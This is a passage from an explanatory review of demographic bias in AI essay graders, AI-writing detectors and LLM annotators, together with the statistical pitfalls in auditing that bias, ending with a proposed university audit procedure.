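The number of training essays from each language does not explain the offset. Korean speakers wrote 56 of them and Spanish speakers 52, yet their offsets had opposite signs. Gayed leaves two explanations open. German speakers' essays may really be better within each band, with more 5s and fewer 4s among those rated high. Or the grader's scores may depend on features linked to a writer's first language, such as typical mistakes or ways of organising an argument, that are not important under the scoring guide.

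The data partly support the first explanation. The offsets closely follow the share of each group's essays that examiners rated high (a rank correlation of 0.96), and a group with more strong writers would probably have better essays within each band too. But this effect should be modest. If human scores in each group follow a bell curve that fits the group's band shares, medium-band essays by speakers of the European languages would average about 0.1 points higher than those by speakers of the East Asian ones, compared with the grader's gap of 0.33.

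Examiners' mistakes could explain some of the rest, because a strong essay wrongly placed in the medium band is more likely to come from a group with many strong writers. The correlation could also reflect bias, because people whose first language resembles English may write better English and also make mistakes that the grader penalises less.

Gayed cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a trained version of GPT-3.5 was more lenient than examiners toward all four language groups tested, and most lenient toward German speakers. This makes it less likely that the offset is specific to one model. But both studies used the same collection of essays and the same broad bands, so they share an uncertainty about quality. Resolving that uncertainty would require the examiners' original scores or a second set of human ratings.

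### Can a grader tell who wrote an essay?

A grader that sees only the text may still detect signs of the writer's background. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,592 essays by US students on six topics. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed each student's gender, guessed whether the student was a native English speaker, and scored the essay from 1 to 6.

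GPT-4o answered "uncertain" about gender for roughly nine essays in ten. It guessed the language background of nearly every student and was right 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic. Answering "native" every time would have done better on five of the six topics, where it would have been right for 93% to 97% of students. Only 26 non-native speakers wrote about summer projects, so at most 18% of GPT-4o's "non-native" guesses on that topic could have been correct. On the sixth topic, distance learning, a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers, and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

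When GPT-4o had guessed a student's language background correctly, its scores differed from the human scores by 0.21 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had guessed wrongly or answered "uncertain", its errors were 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. Yang and colleagues conclude that scoring bias is stronger when the model recognises a student's background.

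This pattern does not show that recognizing a writer as non-native causes the errors. The guess and the score came from separate sessions, so the guess could not have influenced the score directly. The non-native speakers GPT-4o identified probably had the most noticeable mistakes in their English, and such essays may be harder to score whoever wrote them. The pattern also reversed on two topics, extracurricular activities and community service, though few non-native speakers wrote about either.

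The paper's regression is also hard to interpret. Errors "increase" by 0.5 points for non-native speakers whom GPT-4o correctly identified, but some of the average errors are negative, so the regression seems to measure signed error. An increase could mean a shift toward leniency or harshness instead of larger mistakes. The study found little gender bias in either case.

### Small gaps between broad groups

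Other studies have mostly found small gaps. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) compared how open models and closed ones such as GPT-4 scored writing from a Cambridge exam for upper-intermediate learners of English. Eight models scored the texts after seeing three scored examples. The researchers compared signed errors between Asian and non-Asian writers, and between writers aged 25 or under and older ones.

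The gaps were close to zero for argumentative essays and letters, but reached 5% for commentaries and suggestions. Llama 3, an open model, had gaps similar to GPT-4's. Oketch and colleagues call the gaps relatively mild, but if the 5% is a share of the scoring scale, the largest are close to Gayed's 0.33-point gap, about 7% of a five-point scale. Broad groups can also hide differences within them. In Gayed's results, German and Italian speakers had very different offsets, but both would count as non-Asian.

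In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored about 5,200 US school essays on a six-point scale. Its average score for each group of students was fairly close to the human graders' average, but it gave far more 3s and 4s than they did and never gave a 6.

A grader that pulls scores toward the middle can have different average errors for two groups even if it gives equally good essays the same score. Suppose a grader halves every essay's distance from a score of 3. If human raters give one group an average of 4, the grader would give that group an average of 3.5, which is half a point too low. A group with a human average of 3 would have no average error.

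This may help explain a 2024 analysis by ETS researchers, in which GPT-4o marked Asian American students down more than other groups, according to The Hechinger Report. In the essays that Burleigh and colleagues used, human raters gave Asian and Pacific Islander students higher scores than Black students. If the same was true of the ETS essays, a grader that rarely gives high scores would tend to lower Asian American students' scores more. Comparing only essays with the same human score would show whether any gap remained.

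### Changing only the style

Comparisons between real groups cannot fully separate style from quality. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate them with a matched-text design. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and made three versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal mathematics answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

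Two open models graded every version from 1 to 10. They were instructed to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

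All six penalties were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language was also very consistent, at about two points for most essays. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, Qwen's 0.40-point penalty for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that style matters more when grading is more subjective. The programming results support this better than the mathematics results do. In mathematics, both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and their scores barely correlated with the researchers' scores. The models may have treated different styles evenly partly because they failed to distinguish between answers at all.

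The essay penalties may also partly reflect real differences in content. Rewriting an argument in slang can make it vaguer, while an equation stays the same when the words around it change. The researchers wrote the answers and assigned the reference scores themselves, so nobody independent checked that the versions were equally good. The same doubt applies to the dialect conversions used to test reward models.

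How much the penalties lower a group's scores depends on how often its members write in the penalised styles, as with detectors and genre. The penalties therefore do not measure bias against a group, even if they are entirely about style.

### Telling the grader who the student is

A grader can also receive a student's background directly, from a teacher's prompt or a school's records. Experiments on this change only the description of the student, not the essay, so writing quality cannot explain a change in score.

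In *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents on a 100-point scale. Adding demographic details to the prompt raised scores by 2.2 points on average. Adding a scoring rubric lowered them by 3.0 points, and adding both left scores about the same as with neither.

Most of the significant increases were similar in size, including those for White students (1.7 points), Hispanic students (1.8) and mixed-race students (2.2). The increase was not significant for Black or Asian students, which could reflect a real difference or smaller samples. An equal increase would not favour any group, but it would distort comparisons if a teacher described only some students to the grader. The study invented the students' religion and economic status because the original data did not include them.

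In an earlier experiment, which Mishra summarises in *BAIS*, Warr, Oster and Isaac gave ChatGPT identical passages with different descriptions of the student. ChatGPT gave higher scores when the description mentioned race, but its scores did not differ significantly between students described as Black and those described as White.

Details in the work itself can also imply the writer's background. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026) gave eight models two mathematics worksheets with the same problems and mistakes. One mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Each model graded each worksheet 30 times.

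Five models gave every copy full marks despite the mistakes, so their scores could not reveal a bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the worksheet with the wealthier student's details 10.2 percentage points higher, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2.1 points higher. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The test used only one pair of worksheets, so the 30 repetitions show that a model responds consistently to that pair, not that it scores wealthier students higher in general.

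Telling a model a student's identity can affect its written feedback as well as its scores. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 essays by eighth-graders, sometimes adding a sentence about the student's race, gender, achievement, motivation or learning needs. Students described by race, language or disability often received more praise and less substantive criticism for the same essay. Some changes could be appropriate, since a teacher might reasonably explain grammar differently to an English learner, but giving a student less criticism because of race is harder to justify.

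Names associated with a race or gender produced smaller and less consistent changes than stating the race or gender did. Results from one kind of cue may therefore not apply to another. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's identity to seven models and found that the choice of cue could change conclusions about bias.

Teachers are unlikely to state a student's race when asking for a grade, but learning platforms often already hold records of students' language status and past achievement, as The Hechinger Report points out. A school could prevent any effect of stated identity by keeping those records out of the grader's prompt, but the student's writing style could still affect the grade. In the essay experiment, the models penalised style even when they were told to ignore it.

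## What must be assumed before a measured gap counts as real?

A gap in error rates can come from the detector or grader, or from how researchers chose, labelled and grouped the texts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and catches 90% of machine-written ones, whoever submits them. A researcher collects essays that students say they wrote themselves, but ChatGPT wrote 2% of those from one group and 10% of those from another. The detector will flag 2.8% of the first group's essays and 9.9% of the second's. If the researcher counts every flag as an error, the detector's error rate will look more than three times as high for the second group, although it wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays in both.

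### Is the human writing human?

Researchers usually guard against this by using texts that predate AI writing tools. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* counts flags on abstracts from 2013–2015 as errors but reports only a "flag rate" for those from 2023–2025. However, old texts may not reflect current assignments and students. Developers also train detectors on old human writing, so a detector may already have learned to classify the texts in a public collection as human. For newer writing, a school could have students write under supervision. Hao recommends weighing keystroke logs or video of the writing session alongside a detector's score, and the same records could confirm who wrote the essays used in an audit.

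Dates don't settle how to class a text that a person wrote and a model then edited. When Gemini 3 Flash edited the 2013–2015 abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38%. Pangram's higher rate means that it caught more machine text if the edited abstracts count as machine-written, but that it raised more false alarms if they count as human because the research and original wording were the authors' own. The label also determines whom a gap harms. GPTZero flagged 58% of the edited recent abstracts in theology and 46% in chemistry, so depending on the label, it either catches AI use better in theology or more often flags theologians for using help that their university may allow.

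An audit must therefore state in advance which kinds of help are allowed, though some cases will remain unclear. Garland points out that a student who brainstorms with a language model and then writes alone fits neither label neatly.

The "machine" label has the same problem. The machine-written essays in *BAID* are human essays that language models edited, with instructions to keep their meaning and paragraph structure. Detectors tend to miss edited text more often than text a model writes from scratch. In the study of abstracts, GPTZero missed 62% of the edited 2013–2015 abstracts but 16% of the new ones that Gemini wrote from the articles. Detection rates in *BAID* may therefore understate how often detectors would catch students who submit fully generated essays.

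### Whose ratings count as correct?

The human ratings behind a grader's reference labels can be more reliable for some groups than for others. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many communities, agreement between human raters on whether an answer was right ranged from a kappa of 0.59 for Ukrainian to a perfect 1.00 for Luganda.

Unreliable labels can create a gap on their own. Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of answers in each of two languages. The human labels are wrong for 2% of answers in the first language and 15% in the second, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The grader matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

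agreement = (1 − grader error) × (1 − label error) + grader error × label error

This gives 88% in the first language and 78% in the second, a 10-point gap even though the grader is equally good in both. To check for this, researchers should have at least two people label each answer in every language and report how often the labelers agree.

Groups of people may answer some questions differently, such as whether a comment is offensive, without any group being wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) examined whose answers language-model graders reproduce. They compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of workplace emails on a five-point scale.

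They compared the whole spread of ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. Four men rated one comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. Matching the men's ratings to the women's takes an average move of one step per rating, out of a possible four, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

The models' ratings were most similar to those of White and college-educated people when the prompt said nothing about the rater. Among models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers use as graders, similarity was on average 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters. That difference is like moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. The models matched men and women about equally well.

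The size of the racial gap is uncertain because the groups had different numbers of raters per text. A single rating is easy to miss, but five ratings usually spread over several points of the scale, so almost any prediction comes fairly close. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the gap shrank, but every instruction-trained model still matched White raters better. The pattern also varied by task, and on offensiveness three of the 12 instruction-trained models did not match White raters better than Black raters.

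Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, found that error rates were mostly similar across groups of raters on three other datasets, which covered irony, sarcasm and hate speech about Brexit. They took 1,000 human judgments from each dataset and had an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, label the same texts with three prompts. They then tested whether the model disagreed more often with some groups of raters than others. None of the 21 tests was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

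The largest gap was in the sarcasm data, where the model disagreed with 38% of judgments by Black raters and 23% to 30% of those by other groups (p = 0.161). That p-value does not rule out a sizeable gap, because Black raters made only 117 of the judgments. Their rate was 10 points higher than the 28% for White raters, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 19 points if the judgments were independent. But this comparison was chosen after seeing which gap was largest, so it isn't good evidence that the gap is real.

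The same researchers did find a gap by age in their main experiments. They used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups found a set of comments. The estimates were off by 25 to 28 percentage points for raters aged 50 or over and by 8 to 14 points for those aged 18 to 34.

Similar error rates can also hide a difference in the direction of the errors. In the Brexit data, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled the same tweets. One group called 5% of the sampled tweets hateful and the other called 21% hateful, yet the model's error rates for the two groups never differed by more than 4 points. When the prompt does not describe the rater, the model gives a tweet essentially the same label whichever group it is compared with, so its signed error must differ by about 16 points between the groups. A researcher who used the model to estimate the share of hateful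 tweets would get a figure much closer to one group's than to the other's.

Researchers who lack raters from some group might ask a model to answer as a member of that group. But Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling instruction-trained models to answer as a Black person reduced their similarity to Black raters by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by about 1.5 times that difference.

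People also find it hard to predict the views of a group they don't belong to. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that raters made larger errors when predicting the other gender's judgments than their own gender's, especially when women predicted men's. It is safest to recruit raters from every group in the comparison.

### Deciding who belongs to a group

Group labels can come from the writers themselves, from official records or from the text. Mistakes in the first two usually shrink a gap. Suppose a detector's false-positive rate is 5% for second-language writers and 1% for native speakers, but 20% of the people recorded as second-language writers are native speakers and 10% of those recorded as native speakers are not. If the mistakes have nothing to do with how people write, the measured rates are 4.2% and 1.4%:

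measured gap = true gap × (1 − share misfiled in one group − share misfiled in the other)

Here, a true gap of 4 points becomes 2.8.

The groups in the records can also differ from the ones a researcher wants to compare. Comparing English-language learners with their classmates, for example, combines the effect of a student's first language with the effect of weaker English. Some groups may also be too small to analyze. Occhipinti and colleagues had to exclude Hispanic and non-binary raters because too few had taken part.

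Inferring a writer's group from the text can inflate the measured gap if the inference relies on the same features that cause the detector's errors. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of essays in plain English and 1% of all other essays, whoever wrote them. Of 1,000 second-language writers, 300 write plainly, and of 1,000 native speakers, 100 do. The true false-positive rates are 3.7% and 1.9%. If a researcher doesn't know the writers' first languages and uses software that labels every plain essay as second-language writing and every other essay as native, the measured rates become 10% and 1%. The gap grows from 1.8 points to 9.

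Something similar may affect *BAID*'s results for African American English. The human texts come from a collection of tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They selected the tweets partly by wording, using a statistical model that linked vocabulary to the racial makeup of the places people tweeted from. The collection therefore favours tweets with many features of the dialect, so a detector's error rate on it is not the rate for Black writers in general.

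*BAID* also includes texts that language models wrote to imitate each group. Its researchers warn that these texts do not represent the people they imitate and are unsuitable for assessing fairness.

### Natural and matched texts

Comparing actual essays from two groups measures the risk each group faces, at least on assignments like those in the sample. It does not show what causes a gap between them, because the essays may also differ in length, task and quality. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reviewed 73 papers on detection and related topics and found that researchers often took human texts from whatever collections were available. This choice can greatly affect the result, as in work the review cites by Fredrick and Craven, where the direction of a difference in vocabulary changed with the makeup of the human comparison group.

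Matched texts can identify a cause because they differ in only one property. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives further results from the experiment in which ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of 91 TOEFL essays. The essays' perplexity rose significantly, and the number that all seven detectors flagged fell from 18 to one. Word choice therefore affected those detectors' scores, but the experiment does not show how much of the gap between real second-language writers and native speakers comes from it.

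Matched texts can also be artificial. For example, the dialect texts that reward models scored lower than mainstream English were produced by conversion rules. A useful compromise is to have people from both groups answer the same question under the same conditions. This keeps the writing natural and removes differences in the task, though one group may still be more proficient.

Results from two prompts are also comparable only if the prompts ask for the same thing. One prompt in Crayton's study of made-up films, cities and scientists allowed the model to answer hypothetically. A model that followed this instruction would describe a nonexistent film without having been pressured into a mistake. Better scoring cannot correct for this difference between the prompts.

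### When controlling for a feature removes the gap

Researchers often try to make natural texts comparable by adjusting for their differences. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which reweights the whole population to match the subgroup's mix of some feature and then compares their error rates. If the gap disappears, the feature explains it.

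In the example above, 30% of second-language writers' essays are plain. Reweighting all the essays to that mix gives a false-positive rate of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%, the same as the rate for second-language writers. Plain English therefore accounts for the whole gap, but an honest second-language writer is still almost twice as likely as a native speaker to be falsely accused.

Both results are correct. The raw gap measures which writers are harmed, while the adjusted gap measures whether the detector treats equally plain essays differently depending on who wrote them. Adjusting for perplexity, as Stowe and colleagues did with US school essays, can remove part of a gap in the same way.

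Pfohl and colleagues warn that an adjustment can also hide a bad model. A detector that sees only the text gives identical texts identical scores, so a researcher who adjusted for every feature of the text would find no gap in false-positive rates between groups, however poor the detector was.

Whether to adjust an error gap for a feature such as text length depends on why the groups differ in it. If a teacher set one class a shorter assignment, the difference in length comes from the assignment, and a fair comparison should adjust for it. If both classes had half an hour and second-language writers wrote less, length is part of how they write, and adjusting for it understates their risk of being misjudged.

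The effect of an adjustment can also depend on the language. Al Ali and colleagues found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the reverse of the pattern in the TOEFL study. If a detector flags predictable text, adjusting for perplexity would tend to shrink a gap against second-language writers in English, but in Czech it could reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the raw rates.

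A gap that survives these checks still doesn't prove a developer made a mistake. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor generally performs unequally when groups' data differ. In US census survey data, for example, people's other recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial groups in predicting who earned over $50,000, but less of the gap in predicting who had public health insurance.

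### How many texts an audit needs

A detector that makes no errors in an audit may still have an error rate above zero. If its true false-positive rate is 1.9%, the chance that it flags none of 160 human texts is 0.981¹⁶⁰, or just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* texts allows a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, which is nearly 2% for 160 texts. Desklib's lowest false-positive rate for any group of students in *BAID* was 1%, for ninth-graders, but that group had only 52 essays. Even zero errors in 52 essays would allow a true rate of nearly 6%.

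Comparing two groups takes many more texts. To detect a difference between rates *p* and *q* at the 5% significance level in 80% of audits, the number of human texts needed from each group is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

| False-positive rates | Human texts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | about 280 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

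The fewer errors a detector makes, the harder it is to check whether they are spread evenly across groups. A school with a few hundred essays per group can rule out a very large gap in error rates, but it can't rule out that one group's rate is twice another's.

Only some of the labelled responses count toward each of a grader's error rates. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, when the rates are around 20% to 30%, takes 292 responses without unsupported claims for each prompt. In Crayton's balanced sample, 57% of responses had no unsupported claims, so a study would need to label about 510 responses per prompt.

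### Many comparisons and few writers

The more groups an audit compares, the more likely it is to find a gap by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Mehrotra and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Two of their 21 results had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one on average.

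Crayton used Holm's method, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Among 15 pairs of prompts, the largest difference in the scorer's false-positive rates was 32.5 points, but it was not significant after this correction. Corrections also make real gaps harder to find, especially in small groups. An auditor can limit this problem by choosing a few main comparisons in advance and testing any surprising result on new texts.

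Several texts by one person provide less evidence than the same number by different people. Suppose 50 students each submit ten essays, and a detector wrongly flags all ten by one student and none of the rest. The false-positive rate is 2%, but everything known about the errors comes from one person. A standard formula estimates how many independent texts a sample is worth:

effective number = number of texts ÷ [1 + (texts per writer − 1) × *r*]

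Here *r* is the correlation between a detector's decisions on two texts by the same writer. With four essays per student and *r* = 0.3, 2,000 essays give about as much statistical precision as 1,050 essays by different students. An auditor can avoid the problem by using one text per writer, as Chambers and Kelley did with Reddit posts, or can calculate confidence intervals by resampling writers instead of texts.

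The same applies to raters and questions. The Brexit data contain many labels, but each group has only three people, too few to represent Muslim immigrants in the UK or any other group. Crayton's 300 matched cases came from only 112 questions, so the intervals are based on resampling the questions.

### Audits built from hard cases

An auditor with little time may concentrate on flagged or difficult texts, because they contain most of the errors. This helps find failures but can distort estimates of how common they are. Suppose a detector flags 200 of a college's 10,000 essays. The college investigates 100 flagged essays and 100 others, and finds that students wrote 60 of the flagged ones and 95 of the others. The detector flagged 60 of these 155 student-written essays, or 39%. But each flagged essay in the sample represents two at the college, and each of the others represents 98. With those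 weights, the estimated false-positive rate is 120 out of 9,430, or 1.3%.

In Crayton's study, the direction of a comparison between two prompts depended on the sample. According to the reference labels, the "authority" prompt produced unsupported claims 25 points more often than the "existence" prompt in a balanced sample, but 5 points less often in a sample enriched with difficult responses. Crayton gives no interval for either figure, so chance may explain some of the reversal. The automatic scorer's F1 was also lower in the enriched sample, at 0.669 compared with 0.916 in the balanced one.

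Oversampling is safe when the auditor records each text's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Mehrotra and colleagues' method directs more human labelling to groups on which the model seems less accurate. For politeness ratings by people aged 50 or over, it collected 33% more labels than uniform sampling and reduced the estimate's average error from 13.6 to 11.2 points. Averaged over all age groups, though, it was slightly less accurate than uniform sampling.

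Selection can hide a gap as well as exaggerate one. If a school collects its "human" essays from those its current detector passed, it leaves out the honest essays the detector wrongly flagged. Weighting can't fix this, because those essays had no chance of being selected. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends on factors like these, neither raw nor adjusted comparisons are reliable unless we know how the selection worked.

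### An audit procedure

The steps below build on the audit that Garland proposes for universities, adding confidence intervals and a check of overlapping groups.

1. **Fix the decision.** The university writes down what happens after a flag, which score or label counts as one, which version of the detector it will use, and what AI help students may use. Changing any of these later would require a new audit.
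2. **Sample by group and assignment.** Garland suggests dividing essays by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of assignment. Group labels should come from students or records, not from the essays, and each student should contribute one essay if possible.
3. **Run the detector on human and machine texts.** Garland recommends using machine-written answers to the same assignments, so that the university can report a detection rate next to each false-positive rate.
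4. **Report each rate with its count and interval.** Suppose the detector flags 46 of 2,300 essays by second-language writers and 23 of 2,300 by native speakers. The rates are 2.0% (95% interval 1.5% to 2.7%) and 1.0% (0.7% to 1.5%), and the difference is 1 point (0.3 to 1.7).
5. **Check the intersections.** Suppose 230 of the second-language writers' essays are lab reports, and 12 of the 46 flags fall on them. The rate for those reports is 5.2% (3.0% to 8.9%), compared with 1.6% for the group's other essays. If the university had not planned this comparison, it should repeat it on new lab reports before relying on it.

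Garland's last step is to set a separate threshold for each combination of group and assignment and use the detector only for combinations that pass the audit. Separate thresholds for groups of writers have the practical and legal problems described earlier. Restricting the detector by assignment is easier, because the university can stop using it on lab reports without asking who wrote them.

An audit of a grader can follow the same order, but the auditors would first specify the comparison the grader will be used to make, such as which of two models is better in Swahili. People who know the language well would then label both models' answers to the same questions. The auditors would report the difference between the grader's comparison and the human one, with an uncertainty interval.
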